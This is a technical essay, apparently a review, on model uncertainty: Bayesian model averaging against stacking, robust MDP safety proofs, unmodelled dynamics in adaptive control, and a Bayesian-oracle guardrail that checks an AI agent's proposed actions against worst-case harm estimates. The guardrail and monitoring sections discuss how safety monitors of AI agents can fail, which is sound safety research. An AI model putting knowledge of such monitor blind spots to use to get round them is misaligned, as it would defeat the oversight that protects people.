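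The priors can still cause problems at realistic sample sizes. In one simulation, Yao and colleagues used 15 regression models, each with one more variable than the last, and generated the data from the largest. With plenty of data, most of the methods they compared put their full weight on the true model, but Bayesian model averaging (BMA) did not. They attribute this to the priors for the parameters.

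Statisticians use three names from Bernardo and Smith for the relation between the truth and the list:

- M-closed: the true model is one of the candidates, though nobody knows which.
- M-complete: a true model exists and someone can conceive of it, but it is too complex or unwieldy to put on the list.
- M-open: the true model is not on the list, and nobody can write it down.

The line between M-complete and M-open problems is disputed. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve "M-open" for problems where no true model is even conceivable. The distinction matters for theorems, since a proof that a method approaches the true model assumes that one exists. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats scientific discovery as generally M-open and every available model as a provisional approximation. Modeling an economy or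 an ecosystem is surely M-open too.

### Two candidates that are equally wrong

An example shows what can happen when the true model is not among the candidates. Suppose each observation is drawn with equal probability from one of two normal distributions with variance 1, one centred at −1 and the other at +1. The analyst considers only two models, one in which every observation comes from the distribution at −1 and one in which every observation comes from the distribution at +1.

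Neither candidate has free parameters, so the marginal likelihood is just the likelihood. With equal priors, the log odds in favour of +1 after n observations are

log odds = 2(y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

The observations have a mean of zero and a variance of 2, half from the spread within each distribution and half from the distance between them. The log odds therefore have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2√(2n), which is about 28 for 100 observations. A result one standard deviation from zero means odds of about two trillion to one. In roughly 87 percent of data sets of this size, one candidate gets more than 99 percent of the posterior, and which one is a matter of chance. More data make this worse, because the standard deviation grows with n.

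If the candidate model centered at +1 gets nearly all the weight, Bayesian model averaging puts the probability of a value below −1 at about 2 percent, when the true probability is 26 percent. The average would falsely reassure someone who had to prove that such values are rare, even though it was supposed to include the uncertainty about structure.

When one wrong model is nearer to the truth than the others, the posterior settles on it. Here the two are equally near, and it still settles on one. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that this happens in general when two models are equally wrong and make different predictions. In large data sets, the posterior probability of each model goes to zero or one. They also consider near ties, which are more realistic. In their example, a coin is fair, and the two models have a chance of heads of 0.42 and 0.60. The 0.42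 model is less wrong and eventually gets nearly all of the posterior, but after 1,000 tosses the worse model has more than 99 percent of it in about 15 percent of data sets. The risk of such a result stays above 1 percent until there are more than 11,000 tosses. Yang and Zhu suspect that this is a major reason why biologists so often get posteriors near 100 percent for evolutionary trees, including trees that contradict each other.

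Economists have had similar trouble. In a comparison of nine versions of a standard macroeconomic model, one version received a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35 percent of the resampled data sets, one version had a posterior probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine.

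They also derived how much the log of the ratio of marginal likelihoods, log B, varies from one data set to another. For two linear regressions that assume the same noise variance σ², when the true noise variance is σ*², it is

Var(log B) = (σ*²/σ²) · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + ½ (σ*²/σ²)² · ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the closest that each model can come to the true mean values, and ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures the flexibility that the models do not share. For the mixture example, the formula gives 2 × 400 + 0 = 800, and the square root is again about 28. Overconfidence is therefore most likely when the models lie far apart, have different kinds of flexibility or assume too little noise. This means BMA is most likely to produce false certainty with a short list of very different structures, even though listing such structures seems a sensible way to cover the possibilities.

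### Stacking

Stacking drops the idea that a weight is the probability of a model being true. It chooses the weights that make the combined forecast best at predicting observations left out of the fit. In the version of Yao and colleagues, the weights maximize

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ), with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

The term p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) is the probability density that model Mₖ assigns to observation i when fitted to all the other observations. Refitting every model n times would be slow, so in practice software approximates these terms from a single fit of each model. Because the logarithm is outside the inner sum, the score applies to the mixture as a whole, and two models can both receive weight if each predicts well the observations that the other predicts poorly.

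In the mixture example, the candidate at +1 gives very little probability to values well below zero, and the candidate at −1 gives very little to values well above zero. A weighting that heavily favors one candidate therefore scores badly on about half of the data. With 100 observations, the stacking weight typically falls within about 0.07 of one half. As data accumulate, the weight approaches one half and the combined forecast approaches the true distribution.

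Le and Clarke prove that, in M-complete problems, the score on left-out observations approaches the expected score on new ones, so the stacking weights come to minimize the posterior expected loss. Zulj and colleagues prove that, for certain linear regressions, the loss under stacking approaches the loss under the best possible weights. In the limit, the combination does at least as well as any single candidate, but it is compared only with what the listed models can achieve.

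Stacking does well in the mixture example because the truth is a mixture of the candidates. If the truth were a single normal distribution centred at zero with variance 1, stacking would still give each candidate a weight of one half, and the forecast would have a variance of 2. Yao and colleagues show the same limitation in an example where the truth is centred at 3.4 and eight candidates are centred at the whole numbers from 1 to 8. BMA converges on the candidate at 3. Stacking predicts better than BMA except at the smallest sample sizes, but no weighting of the eight candidates reproduces the truth.

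In a starker case from Le and Clarke, two unrelated variables both contribute to an outcome, and each candidate model includes only one of them. Stacking gives each candidate a weight of one half, so the combined prediction contains only half of each effect. Averaging a model of one mechanism with a model of another does not produce a model in which both operate. Le and Clarke let the weights add up to more than one, which solves the problem for single-number predictions. This is harder to do for probability distributions, because the total probability has to be one.

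Stacking has a practical advantage over BMA when the list of models contains duplicates. Yao and colleagues added extra copies of the candidate at 4 to their list. Under BMA with equal priors, the copies together gained weight and the forecast got worse, while stacking was unaffected apart from numerical noise. Stacking is weaker on small samples because the scores on left-out observations are noisy. Yao and colleagues found the usual approximation poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

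### Lists that a language model writes

Both methods start from a list of candidate models, which until recently a person had to write. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) uses a language model to write it. The user describes the problem in plain words and supplies the data. The language model writes many candidate models as probabilistic programs, software fits each one, and BMA combines the results. The prior over structures is how often the language model writes each program. Sampling from the language model already accounts for this prior, so each sampled program gets a weight proportional to its marginal likelihood.

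Domke usually generated 1,024 programs per problem. In one problem, a user had recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and wanted to know the chance of rain on the next day. The unweighted average of the 960 programs that could be fitted gave a 57 percent chance, while BMA gave 79 percent, mostly because of a single program with dependence across several days. In a problem about opinion polls, one program received essentially all the weight, and the result looked no better than the unweighted average. In a third problem, about the density of gold along a rod, only 71 of 16,384 programs worked with the larger data set. One of them received nearly all the weight, and the weighted result was clearly better than the unweighted average. Concentration on one program is therefore not always a fault, because one program can be much better than the rest.

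The weights also depend on how a model is written as a program, which should not matter. Domke's procedure cannot compute the marginal likelihood exactly, so it uses a lower bound. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) shows that this bound can differ between two programs that express the same model. The paper's main example estimates an effect for each of eight schools. A program can draw a school's effect directly from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread (the "centred" form), or draw a standard normal number and then scale and shift it. Domke's procedure gave the second form 1.9 times the weight of the first, and 8.9 times in a simulated case with 64 groups. With a cruder approximation the ratio reached 31.9, and for some models the centred form received more weight.

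Xu also collected 360 programs from six language models. Among the programs he could classify, GPT-4o mini always used the centred form and Claude Opus 5 never did, so a structure's weight depends partly on which language model wrote the program. He can largely fix this by generating both forms of a program, checking numerically that they match and keeping the tighter bound. A factor of nine is also small compared with odds of trillions to one, so the flaw matters mainly when the evidence only slightly favours one structure over another.

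Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, replaced BMA with stacking in the same procedure. They took three tasks from a US government data set on natural hazards, each asking for the expected annual losses of counties. For each task, a language model wrote 250 programs. The researchers fitted the valid ones to 20 counties and scored the combined forecasts on 10 others, with higher scores better:

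| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Score with BMA | Score with stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) concentrated its weight on one program each time, much as theory suggests, while stacking spread the weight over two or three. The two methods forecast about equally well. Bhide and colleagues argue that stacking helps by representing uncertainty about the model rather than by improving accuracy, though they accept that they have not shown that its weights reflect the true uncertainty.

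The equal scores are weak evidence. A test on ten counties can detect only a large difference. Twenty counties are also very few for fitting so many weights, and the objective included a penalty for moving away from the BMA weights. In the hurricane task, the program that BMA selected is not among the three with noticeable stacking weight, yet the scores are almost the same. Presumably the programs made similar forecasts for those ten counties, so the weights hardly mattered. A proper test would need counties where the programs disagree, such as ones far more exposed than any in the training data. The results so far suggest that spreading the weight reduced accuracy very little here, but they don't show any benefit from it.

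The scores for floods and wildfires are also very poor. Even if −370 is a total over ten counties, that is −37 per county. With losses measured in millions of dollars, a forecast that spread its probability evenly from zero to ten billion dollars would score about −9 for any loss in that range. Either something went wrong in the computation or none of the programs with any weight described the held-out losses well, and choosing between BMA and stacking would fix neither problem.

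### Structures that nobody proposed

Stacking, like BMA, gives no weight to a structure that is not among the candidates. Suppose someone models the simple machine with two straight lines, with slopes of 0.65 and 0.50. The steeper line is accurate at very low effort, and the other is accurate at an effort of 6. At an effort of 20, every average of the two predicts between 10 and 13 units of work, but the machine delivers 6.5. Likewise, any weighted average of the logistic, Gompertz and Richards models of the algae has a fixed ceiling, because all three models do.

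Simulations labelled M-open can understate this problem. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) compared stacking with and without the true model among the candidates. The forecasts were broadly comparable, though they were more variable without it. But the missing model belonged to the same family as the nine candidates, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of a missing mechanism.

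One reply is to let the weights depend on the input. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, replace each fixed weight with a function

wₖ(x) = exp(αₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ(x))

and estimate the functions αₖ from the data, with a prior that pulls the weights towards a common average where data are scarce. They show that stacking helps most when different models do well in different regions, which is also where varying weights can add something. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) applies the method to the masses and radii of stars. For the simple machine, the weight could shift from the steep line to the shallow one as effort rises, and the combination would follow the true curve well up to an effort of 6. At 20 it would still predict at least 10.

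A more direct answer is a richer list of candidate models, which language models make easy to produce. The list's value depends more on its variety than on its length. Domke shows that the procedure needs far more samples if the language model rarely writes the programs that fit best, so the language model has to propose a broad range. Le and Clarke prove that the stacking error depends only on the set of predictions that combinations of the models can produce, so near-copies add almost nothing. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) likewise suggests that averaging is more useful when the candidates are dissimilar. Dissimilar candidates also raise the risk of false certainty under BMA, so stacking seems better suited than BMA to a varied list.

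Many statisticians would rather build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. Yao and colleagues prefer this where it is feasible and recommend stacking where it isn't. Riha et al. (2026), in *To select or not to select*, compared a model with the true structure to a simpler model, to selecting between the two, and to averaging them. The full model could overfit when the true effect was small, but it had the best expected performance over the range they considered. For Le and Clarke's two variables, the larger model is a regression on both, which removes the error of one half. Someone still has to work out how to combine the candidates, and a mechanism missing from all of them will be missing from the larger model too.

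The remaining option is to check whether every model on the list is bad. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that an automated scientist keep evidence that the whole list may be bad and not treat a high posterior as confirmation. The usual tool is a posterior predictive check, which simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. If the candidate at +1 in the mixture example has a posterior of 99.9 percent, the check will still show that it fits badly, because samples of 100 values simulated from it have means close to 1, give or take 0.1, while the real sample has a mean near zero. Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, build such checks into a stacking workflow for school reading scores and run them separately within subgroups of pupils.

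*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well automated checks find faults in probabilistic programs. The study used 200 test cases in which a program runs normally but has a known statistical fault, such as a normal distribution for data with extreme outliers. Ordinary software tests caught none of the faults. A set of checks that included predictive ones caught 62 percent, rising to 78 percent when each program was also compared with a small library of standard models, and 88 percent when it was compared with the correct program. The false alarm rate was 2 percent in each case. Between 15 and 47 percent of the working programs that language models wrote from scratch were misspecified. Feedback from the checks also helped language models fix faulty programs. On faults that are invisible in the code, it raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 33 to 92 percent.

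These are good results for faults that leave traces in the data. But at least a fifth of the faults still go undetected when nobody can supply the correct program, and the benchmark contains only faults that its designers thought of. A check also covers only the conditions under which the data were collected, so a check against data from the original algae culture could easily pass a list in which no model includes a nutrient.

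## Safety proofs for models with uncertain parameters

A safety proof can cover a set of models without weighting them. The verifier checks that the safety property holds for every model in the set, which amounts to checking the worst case. Averaging over the models would instead give each one a weight, so a dangerous possibility with a small weight would hardly affect the result.

The usual starting point for systems that move between separate states is the Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every next state given the current state and action. A robust MDP has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single value for each (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). An interval MDP is the simple case in which every probability has a lower and an upper limit.

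### A robot with uncertain probabilities

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, uses the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must avoid collisions. A small version with invented numbers has three states: under way, delivered and collided. The last two are final. Each minute, the robot drives either slowly or fast, and test drives have given these limits for what happens in that minute:

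| | Delivers | Collides | Stays under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| Fast | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.001 to 0.010 | 0.10 to 0.40 |

What probability of eventual delivery can someone guarantee? Let V(s) be the guaranteed probability from state s. It is 1 for "delivered" and 0 for "collided". For "under way", robust value iteration starts at 0 and repeats the update

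V(s) ← max over actions a of [ min over P in the set for (s, a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′) ]

The inner minimum finds the worst probabilities within the limits, which for intervals takes only a sort and some subtraction. The program first gives every next state its lower limit. For slow driving these add up to 0.701, and the program assigns the remaining 0.299 to the worst states first. "Collided" rises to its upper limit of 0.003, "under way" gets the other 0.297, for a total of 0.697, and "delivered" stays at 0.30. The same steps for fast driving give 0.010, 0.39 and 0.60, in the same order. The update is 0.30 + 0.697V for slow driving and 0.60 + 0.39V for fast driving.

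If V takes the larger of the two values at each step, it goes through 0.600, 0.834, 0.925, 0.961, 0.975, 0.980 and 0.983. Fast driving gives the larger value for the first six steps and slow driving from the seventh on. The values approach 0.30/0.303, or 0.990, while fast driving alone would never get above 0.984. Slow driving therefore delivers the package with a probability of at least 99.0 percent, whatever the true numbers are within the limits. If the best single estimates were a 0.4 chance of delivery and 0.002 of collision when slow, and 0.7 and 0.003 when fast, fast driving would have the higher delivery probability in an ordinary MDP, at 99.6 percent compared with 99.5 percent for slow driving.

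A program that stopped once a step changed V by less than 0.01 would stop at the sixth step and recommend driving fast. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) criticizes existing tools for stopping without any guarantee of precision. In this example, V approaches its limit from below, so the early value is too low, which is the safer direction of error. But a program that computed the probability of collision in the same way would also approach it from below, so stopping early would understate the danger. The paper gives algorithms that bound the remaining error at every stage, and the prototype solves models with a million states in under a minute.

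The speed depends on treating the uncertainty about each action separately. In a real warehouse, one slippery floor would affect both slow and fast driving. If the set has to account for such links between different states, computing the worst case can become NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Ignoring the links only adds possibilities, so the proof stays valid, but the result is weaker. In one example from Suilen and colleagues, two actions depend on the same unknown probability. The guaranteed reward is 75 if that probability is fixed before the agent acts, and 55 if the worst value may differ between the two actions.

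### Two sensors and a shared cause

The set in such a proof can be generous about the numbers and still omit what matters. Suppose a vehicle has two redundant obstacle sensors, and tests show that each one fails on between 1 and 2 percent of occasions. The model treats the failures as independent, so a verifier multiplies the two upper limits:

P(both fail) ≤ 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

Suppose that thick fog, which the model omits, disables both sensors at once with probability 0.005. The true probability of joint failure is then at least 0.005, more than twelve times the verified bound. The calculation is correct, and the tests of the individual sensors may be too, since a failure rate of 1 to 2 percent can include half a percent from fog. Widening the intervals would be a poor remedy, because if the model still assumed independence, the upper limit for each sensor would have to rise to about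 7 percent to cover the fog, which contradicts the tests.

Independence is a structural assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues state it openly when they describe this kind of argument: if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². One of their examples is an ensemble of AI models that look for malicious inputs. Models with similar training data could well miss the same inputs, so their independence would need separate evidence. That evidence has to come from joint failures. In 10,000 trials across all kinds of weather, independent sensors should fail together about four times at most, but with the fog they would fail together about 50 times. Trials held only on clear days would not show the difference.

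### Controllers proved stable for unknown parameters

Control engineers argued for a long time about a similar gap. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, to control a system (the "plant") whose parameters are unknown in advance. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes how researchers developed a theory of stable adaptation between 1965 and 1985, mostly for uncertain parameters. By the end of the 1970s, they had proved stability for several families of controllers.

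Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that all these proofs assumed a known relative degree, which is roughly the number of successive lags between the plant's input and its output. Real plants always have some extra fast dynamics that nobody models. To see what these would do, Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant that a designer would take to be first-order, dy/dt = −y + 2u, where u is the input and y the output. In the notation where s stands for differentiation with respect to time, the plant in the simulation was

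y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

The second factor is the part missing from the designer's model. It is close to one for slow signals, and its own motion dies out about fifteen times as fast as that of the first factor. The controller sets u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where r is the command, and tries to make y follow a reference output y_m that obeys dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r. It adjusts both settings in proportion to the error e = y − y_m:

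dk_y/dt = −e·y

dk_r/dt = −e·r

If the first-order model were right, k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 would give a perfect match. The simulations started from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, and the real plant is also stable at these values.

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
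| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | output settles for a long time, k_y drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the real plant lags half a cycle behind its input, so a correction at that frequency pushes in the wrong direction. This cannot happen in the designer's model, because it is first-order and a first-order plant never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle.

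In the last row, the command is zero, so y_m is zero, e equals y, and dk_y/dt = −y². The constant disturbance keeps the measured output away from zero, so k_y keeps falling. This is harmless in the first-order model, where the loop obeys dy/dt = −(1 − 2k_y)y and becomes more stable as k_y falls. With the missing factor included, a standard stability test shows that the loop becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17. The equations imply that this takes around 800 seconds at a disturbance of 3. Rohrs and colleagues report that the time is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so at 0.3 it would be about 22 hours, and the controller would pass any shorter test.

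The stability proofs covered a set of models with infinitely many parameter values, but the real plant was not in that set. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) similarly describes unmodelled dynamics as a plant model that is not in the model set. In a 1983 version of their paper, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not a serious practical alternative to other methods. In the published version, they accepted that the algorithms could be used with a safeguard, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

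### What the repairs required

Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was among the designs that Rohrs and colleagues criticized, said in a commentary published with the 1985 paper that their argument did not capture the whole problem. A constant command contains enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so the two parameters could drift along a line of equally good values. A large, slowly varying command would determine both, and the controller could stop adapting whenever its signals were uninformative. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that such commands help, but warned that the controller may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

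Other researchers changed the adaptive law itself. A dead zone makes the controller ignore errors below some threshold, σ-modification adds a term that pulls the settings back toward zero, and projection keeps them within a fixed range. Each stops the endless drift, but Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, writes that robust versions give up the ideal of following the reference exactly. He also thinks they greatly reduce the problem without removing it entirely when engineers do not fully know the nature of the uncertainty. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that the size of the remaining error under σ-modification depends on the unknown parameter, so nobody can calculate it beforehand.

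Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues gave the clearest reply much later, in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013). They proved that projection keeps the whole system bounded for any bounded command, as long as the missing dynamics belong to a stated class. The plant of Rohrs and colleagues falls in this class for a suitable choice of limits. In the simulations above, for example, the limit has to stop k_y well before it reaches −17.

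This restored a proof, but a weaker one, because it guarantees only a bounded error, which can still be large. The engineer no longer has to describe the missing part, but has to know enough about it to set the limit. No verification tool could have supplied that knowledge from the first-order model, in which every negative k_y is safe. Rohrs and colleagues found the fault by asking which assumption real plants would violate, which seems to have required a good understanding of plants more than skill at proof.

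### Sets that contain several structures

A set of models can also express Knightian uncertainty about structure by including models with different structures. A set of probability distributions used in this way is often called a credal set. A related idea in computer science is nondeterminism, where a model allows several behaviours and the verifier has to check all of them.

For a few rival structures, the natural tool is the multi-environment MDP, a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The agent doesn't know which MDP is the true one. In the sensor example, the list could hold one model with independent failures and one with fog. In the algae example, it could hold the logistic and Monod models, once both were rewritten with discrete states that include the nutrient. A verifier would then not certify that the density never passes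 four million, because the claim fails in the Monod model when the nutrient is doubled.

Suilen and colleagues explain why these lists are harder to solve than intervals. The worst case has to come from one model throughout, not from a mixture of the worst parts of each. The best policy may also need to remember past events, since they are evidence about which model is true. Even deciding whether a policy can reach a goal with probability one is PSPACE-complete when the number of models is arbitrary, so the known algorithms can take time exponential in the size of the problem.

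The other cost is a looser guarantee. For the two sensors, with individual failure rates of at most 2 percent, it depends on what someone is willing to assume about how the failures are related:

| Assumption | Guaranteed limit on joint failure |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.0004 |
| A shared cause has a probability of at most 0.005, and failures are otherwise independent | 0.0052 |
| No assumption | 0.02 |

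Without an assumption about how the failures are related, the second sensor does not improve the guarantee, because the sensors might always fail together. This bound is correct but 50 times as high as the first one. A regulator who required less than one joint failure in a thousand would reject the vehicle even if the failures were independent. The middle row is more useful, but it requires someone to identify shared causes of failure and quantify them.

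Unlike Bayesian model averaging, worst-case analysis gives an implausible model as much influence as a plausible one. This protects against the false certainty described earlier, where one wrong model receives nearly all the weight. But a single far-fetched model can also make every plan unacceptable. The modeller therefore has to decide which structures are too implausible to include, and excluding one has the same effect as giving it a prior probability of zero.

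### When the transitions themselves are unknown

Most algorithms for robust MDPs assume that the modeller knows which transitions are possible and is uncertain only about their probabilities. Meggendorfer and colleagues call this the Constant-Support Assumption. One mathematical reason for it is that an interval that includes zero contains models with different graphs, which can give opposite answers. For example, suppose that collisions are impossible and the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of delivering its package each minute. It will eventually deliver the package with probability one, but if the chance is exactly zero, it never will.

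For some objectives, Meggendorfer and colleagues offer an efficient algorithm with guaranteed precision even when it is uncertain whether certain transitions exist. For others, the user has to choose between a slower algorithm and one without a reliable stopping rule. A cautious modeller could thus include every conceivable transition between the listed states and set the lower limits to zero. This would cover the fog, which only adds a direct route to "both sensors failed", a state already in the model. It would not cover the plant of Rohrs and colleagues, because the missing factor there adds two state variables.

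Recent work aims to have the agent learn and verify its model at the same time. Delgrange finds that existing methods either need an accurate explicit model of what matters for safety, need complete knowledge of the dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. In his warehouse example, a robot trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes having the model estimate how reliable it is in different places, so that a verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified.

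This could work well for the forklifts, where a lack of data signals trouble. It seems less suited to a place the robot has visited a thousand times under the same conditions, where data would be plentiful and the estimated error small until the conditions changed.

Delgrange also discusses safe policy improvement, in which the agent keeps a set of world models consistent with its data and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. So far this works for small problems with data collected in advance. For entirely new situations, he suggests that a language model write candidate world models as programs and revise them when a model checker, a tool that automatically verifies properties of such programs, finds a fault. The checker compares a program with its specification, so it cannot detect that a model of the warehouse has left out the forklifts. Only further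 experience of the warehouse can reveal that, so Delgrange has the agent act and collect new data between rounds. His paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the full system.

### Where the error rate would come from

If no set of parameter values is certain to contain the true ones, one can try to discount the guarantee by the probability that the model is wrong. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues is meant to do this. For n = 1,000 steps and an error probability ε of 0.001 per step, it is about 37 percent. The bound holds if ε caps the probability of an error at each step given no earlier errors. If ε caps only the overall probability of an error at each step, the errors could all occur in different runs, and the guarantee drops to 1 − nε, which is zero here.

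To reach 99 percent over a thousand steps, ε has to be about one in 100,000. Supporting that figure from experience with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 faultless steps, because a system with an error rate of exactly one in 100,000 still has a 5 percent chance of making no errors in that many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a car that drives a million miles safely, from which one might conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. A car with exactly that rate would drive that far without failure 37 percent of the time, so the evidence is rather weak even if nothing changes.

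Dalrymple and colleagues add that conditions may change. For example, human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Such change is the main difficulty with a structural fault. The model without fog has an error rate near zero all summer and a high one in November, so no amount of summer driving can give a value of ε that holds for both. Someone who knows about the fog can estimate how often it occurs, but could then add it to the model. ε is needed for the causes nobody has thought of, and there are no records from which to estimate how often those occur.

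A more practical approach may be to reduce the harm that model errors do. Dalrymple and colleagues want to be able to monitor the relevant parts of a world model while the system runs, and the backup controllers that Rohrs and colleagues recommended could take over when observations leave the predicted range. If such a monitor caught 99 of every 100 model errors in time, the figure of 37 percent would rise to 99 percent. But the error has to become visible before it does damage. In the simulations with a slow drift, the output looked settled until shortly before the instability, so monitoring the output alone would have given little warning. Monitoring k_y would have given plenty of warning, if somebody knew which values were dangerous.

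## A safety bound that holds over many theories of the world

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ depends on how often the world model is wrong, and nobody knows that rate for faults they haven't thought of. An alternative is to keep many world models, use data to determine which remain plausible, and judge each action by the worst prediction among those. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out when this gives a guarantee. They call each world model a theory, which gives probabilities for what the system will observe and for harm, a yes-or-no event. A guardrail checks each action an AI agent proposes and rejects it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit.

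The paper illustrates the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Suppose that nine of ten members put the probability of harm from an action at 0.1 percent, and the tenth puts it at 30 percent. The average, which Bayesian model averaging would use, is about 3 percent, so a guardrail with a limit of 5 percent would allow the action. That would be a bad mistake if the tenth member were right. Using the highest estimate avoids this mistake, because the correct member's estimate can't be higher than that. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method also needs a rule for which theories to include.

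### Independent observations

The simpler of the two main results assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true theory, that the theories form a finite or infinite list, and that the true theory has a prior probability above zero. The posterior probability of the true theory then approaches one as data accumulate. For each action, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true probability.

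The proof takes one line. Write p for a theory's posterior and h for the probability of harm it predicts, with τ* for the true theory and τ′ for the one the guardrail picks. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

p(τ*)·h(τ′) ≥ p(τ′)·h(τ′) ≥ p(τ*)·h(τ*)

The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true theory, and the right inequality holds because τ′ maximizes the product. Dividing by p(τ*) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*).

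The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. In the rain example, the true 50 percent model gains an average of 0.14 in log odds per day on the 25 percent model, so if it starts at odds of 1 to 99, the odds are even after roughly 32 days. Against a rival closer to the truth, this would take longer. Someone using the guardrail can't tell whether the true theory has caught up, since they don't know which theory is true.

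### Observations that depend on past actions

An agent's actions affect what it observes later, so its observations are not independent. Those observations may also never distinguish between some theories. Bengio and colleagues describe one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the recording works, both predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change. The true theory may therefore never have the highest posterior, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior.

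The proof of this follows the quantity W, which is one divided by the posterior of the true theory:

1. Each new observation multiplies W by a ratio. The numerator is the probability that all the theories together, weighted by their posteriors, gave to the observation. The denominator is the probability that the true theory gave to it.
2. If the true theory generates the observations, this ratio is at most one on average. W therefore doesn't rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale.
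3. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity of this kind has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value.

In the rain example with equal priors, W starts at 2. Together, the two models give a 37.5 percent chance of rain. A wet day lowers W to 1.5 and a dry day raises it to 2.5, and since both are equally likely, the average stays at 2. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that makes no money on average. If the stock had more than a one-in-twenty chance of rising twentyfold, someone could expect to profit by buying it and waiting.

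Setting k = 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 0.01 and the allowed failure rate δ is 5 percent, the posterior stays at or above 0.0005 in at least 95 percent of runs.

The guardrail uses this to choose its committee. It ranks the theories by posterior and admits a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Any theory with a posterior of at least α gets in, because the combined posterior can't exceed one. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, and

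h(τ*) ≤ the largest h(τ) among the theories in the set

at every step and for every action. With the numbers above, α has to be below 0.0005. An invented example with five theories shows how much depends on this threshold:

| Posterior | Predicted harm | In the set at α = 0.05 | In the set at α just under 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9000 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| 0.0900 | 0.002 | yes | yes |
| 0.0090 | 0.02 | no | yes |
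| 0.0009 | 0.3 | no | yes |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | no | no |

The average prediction is 0.0016. The guardrail's estimate is 0.002 at the higher threshold and 0.3 at the lower threshold, but only the lower threshold comes with the guarantee. At that threshold, the set can contain up to about 2,000 theories, since the theory ranked n-th has at most 1/n of the combined posterior. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding the set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

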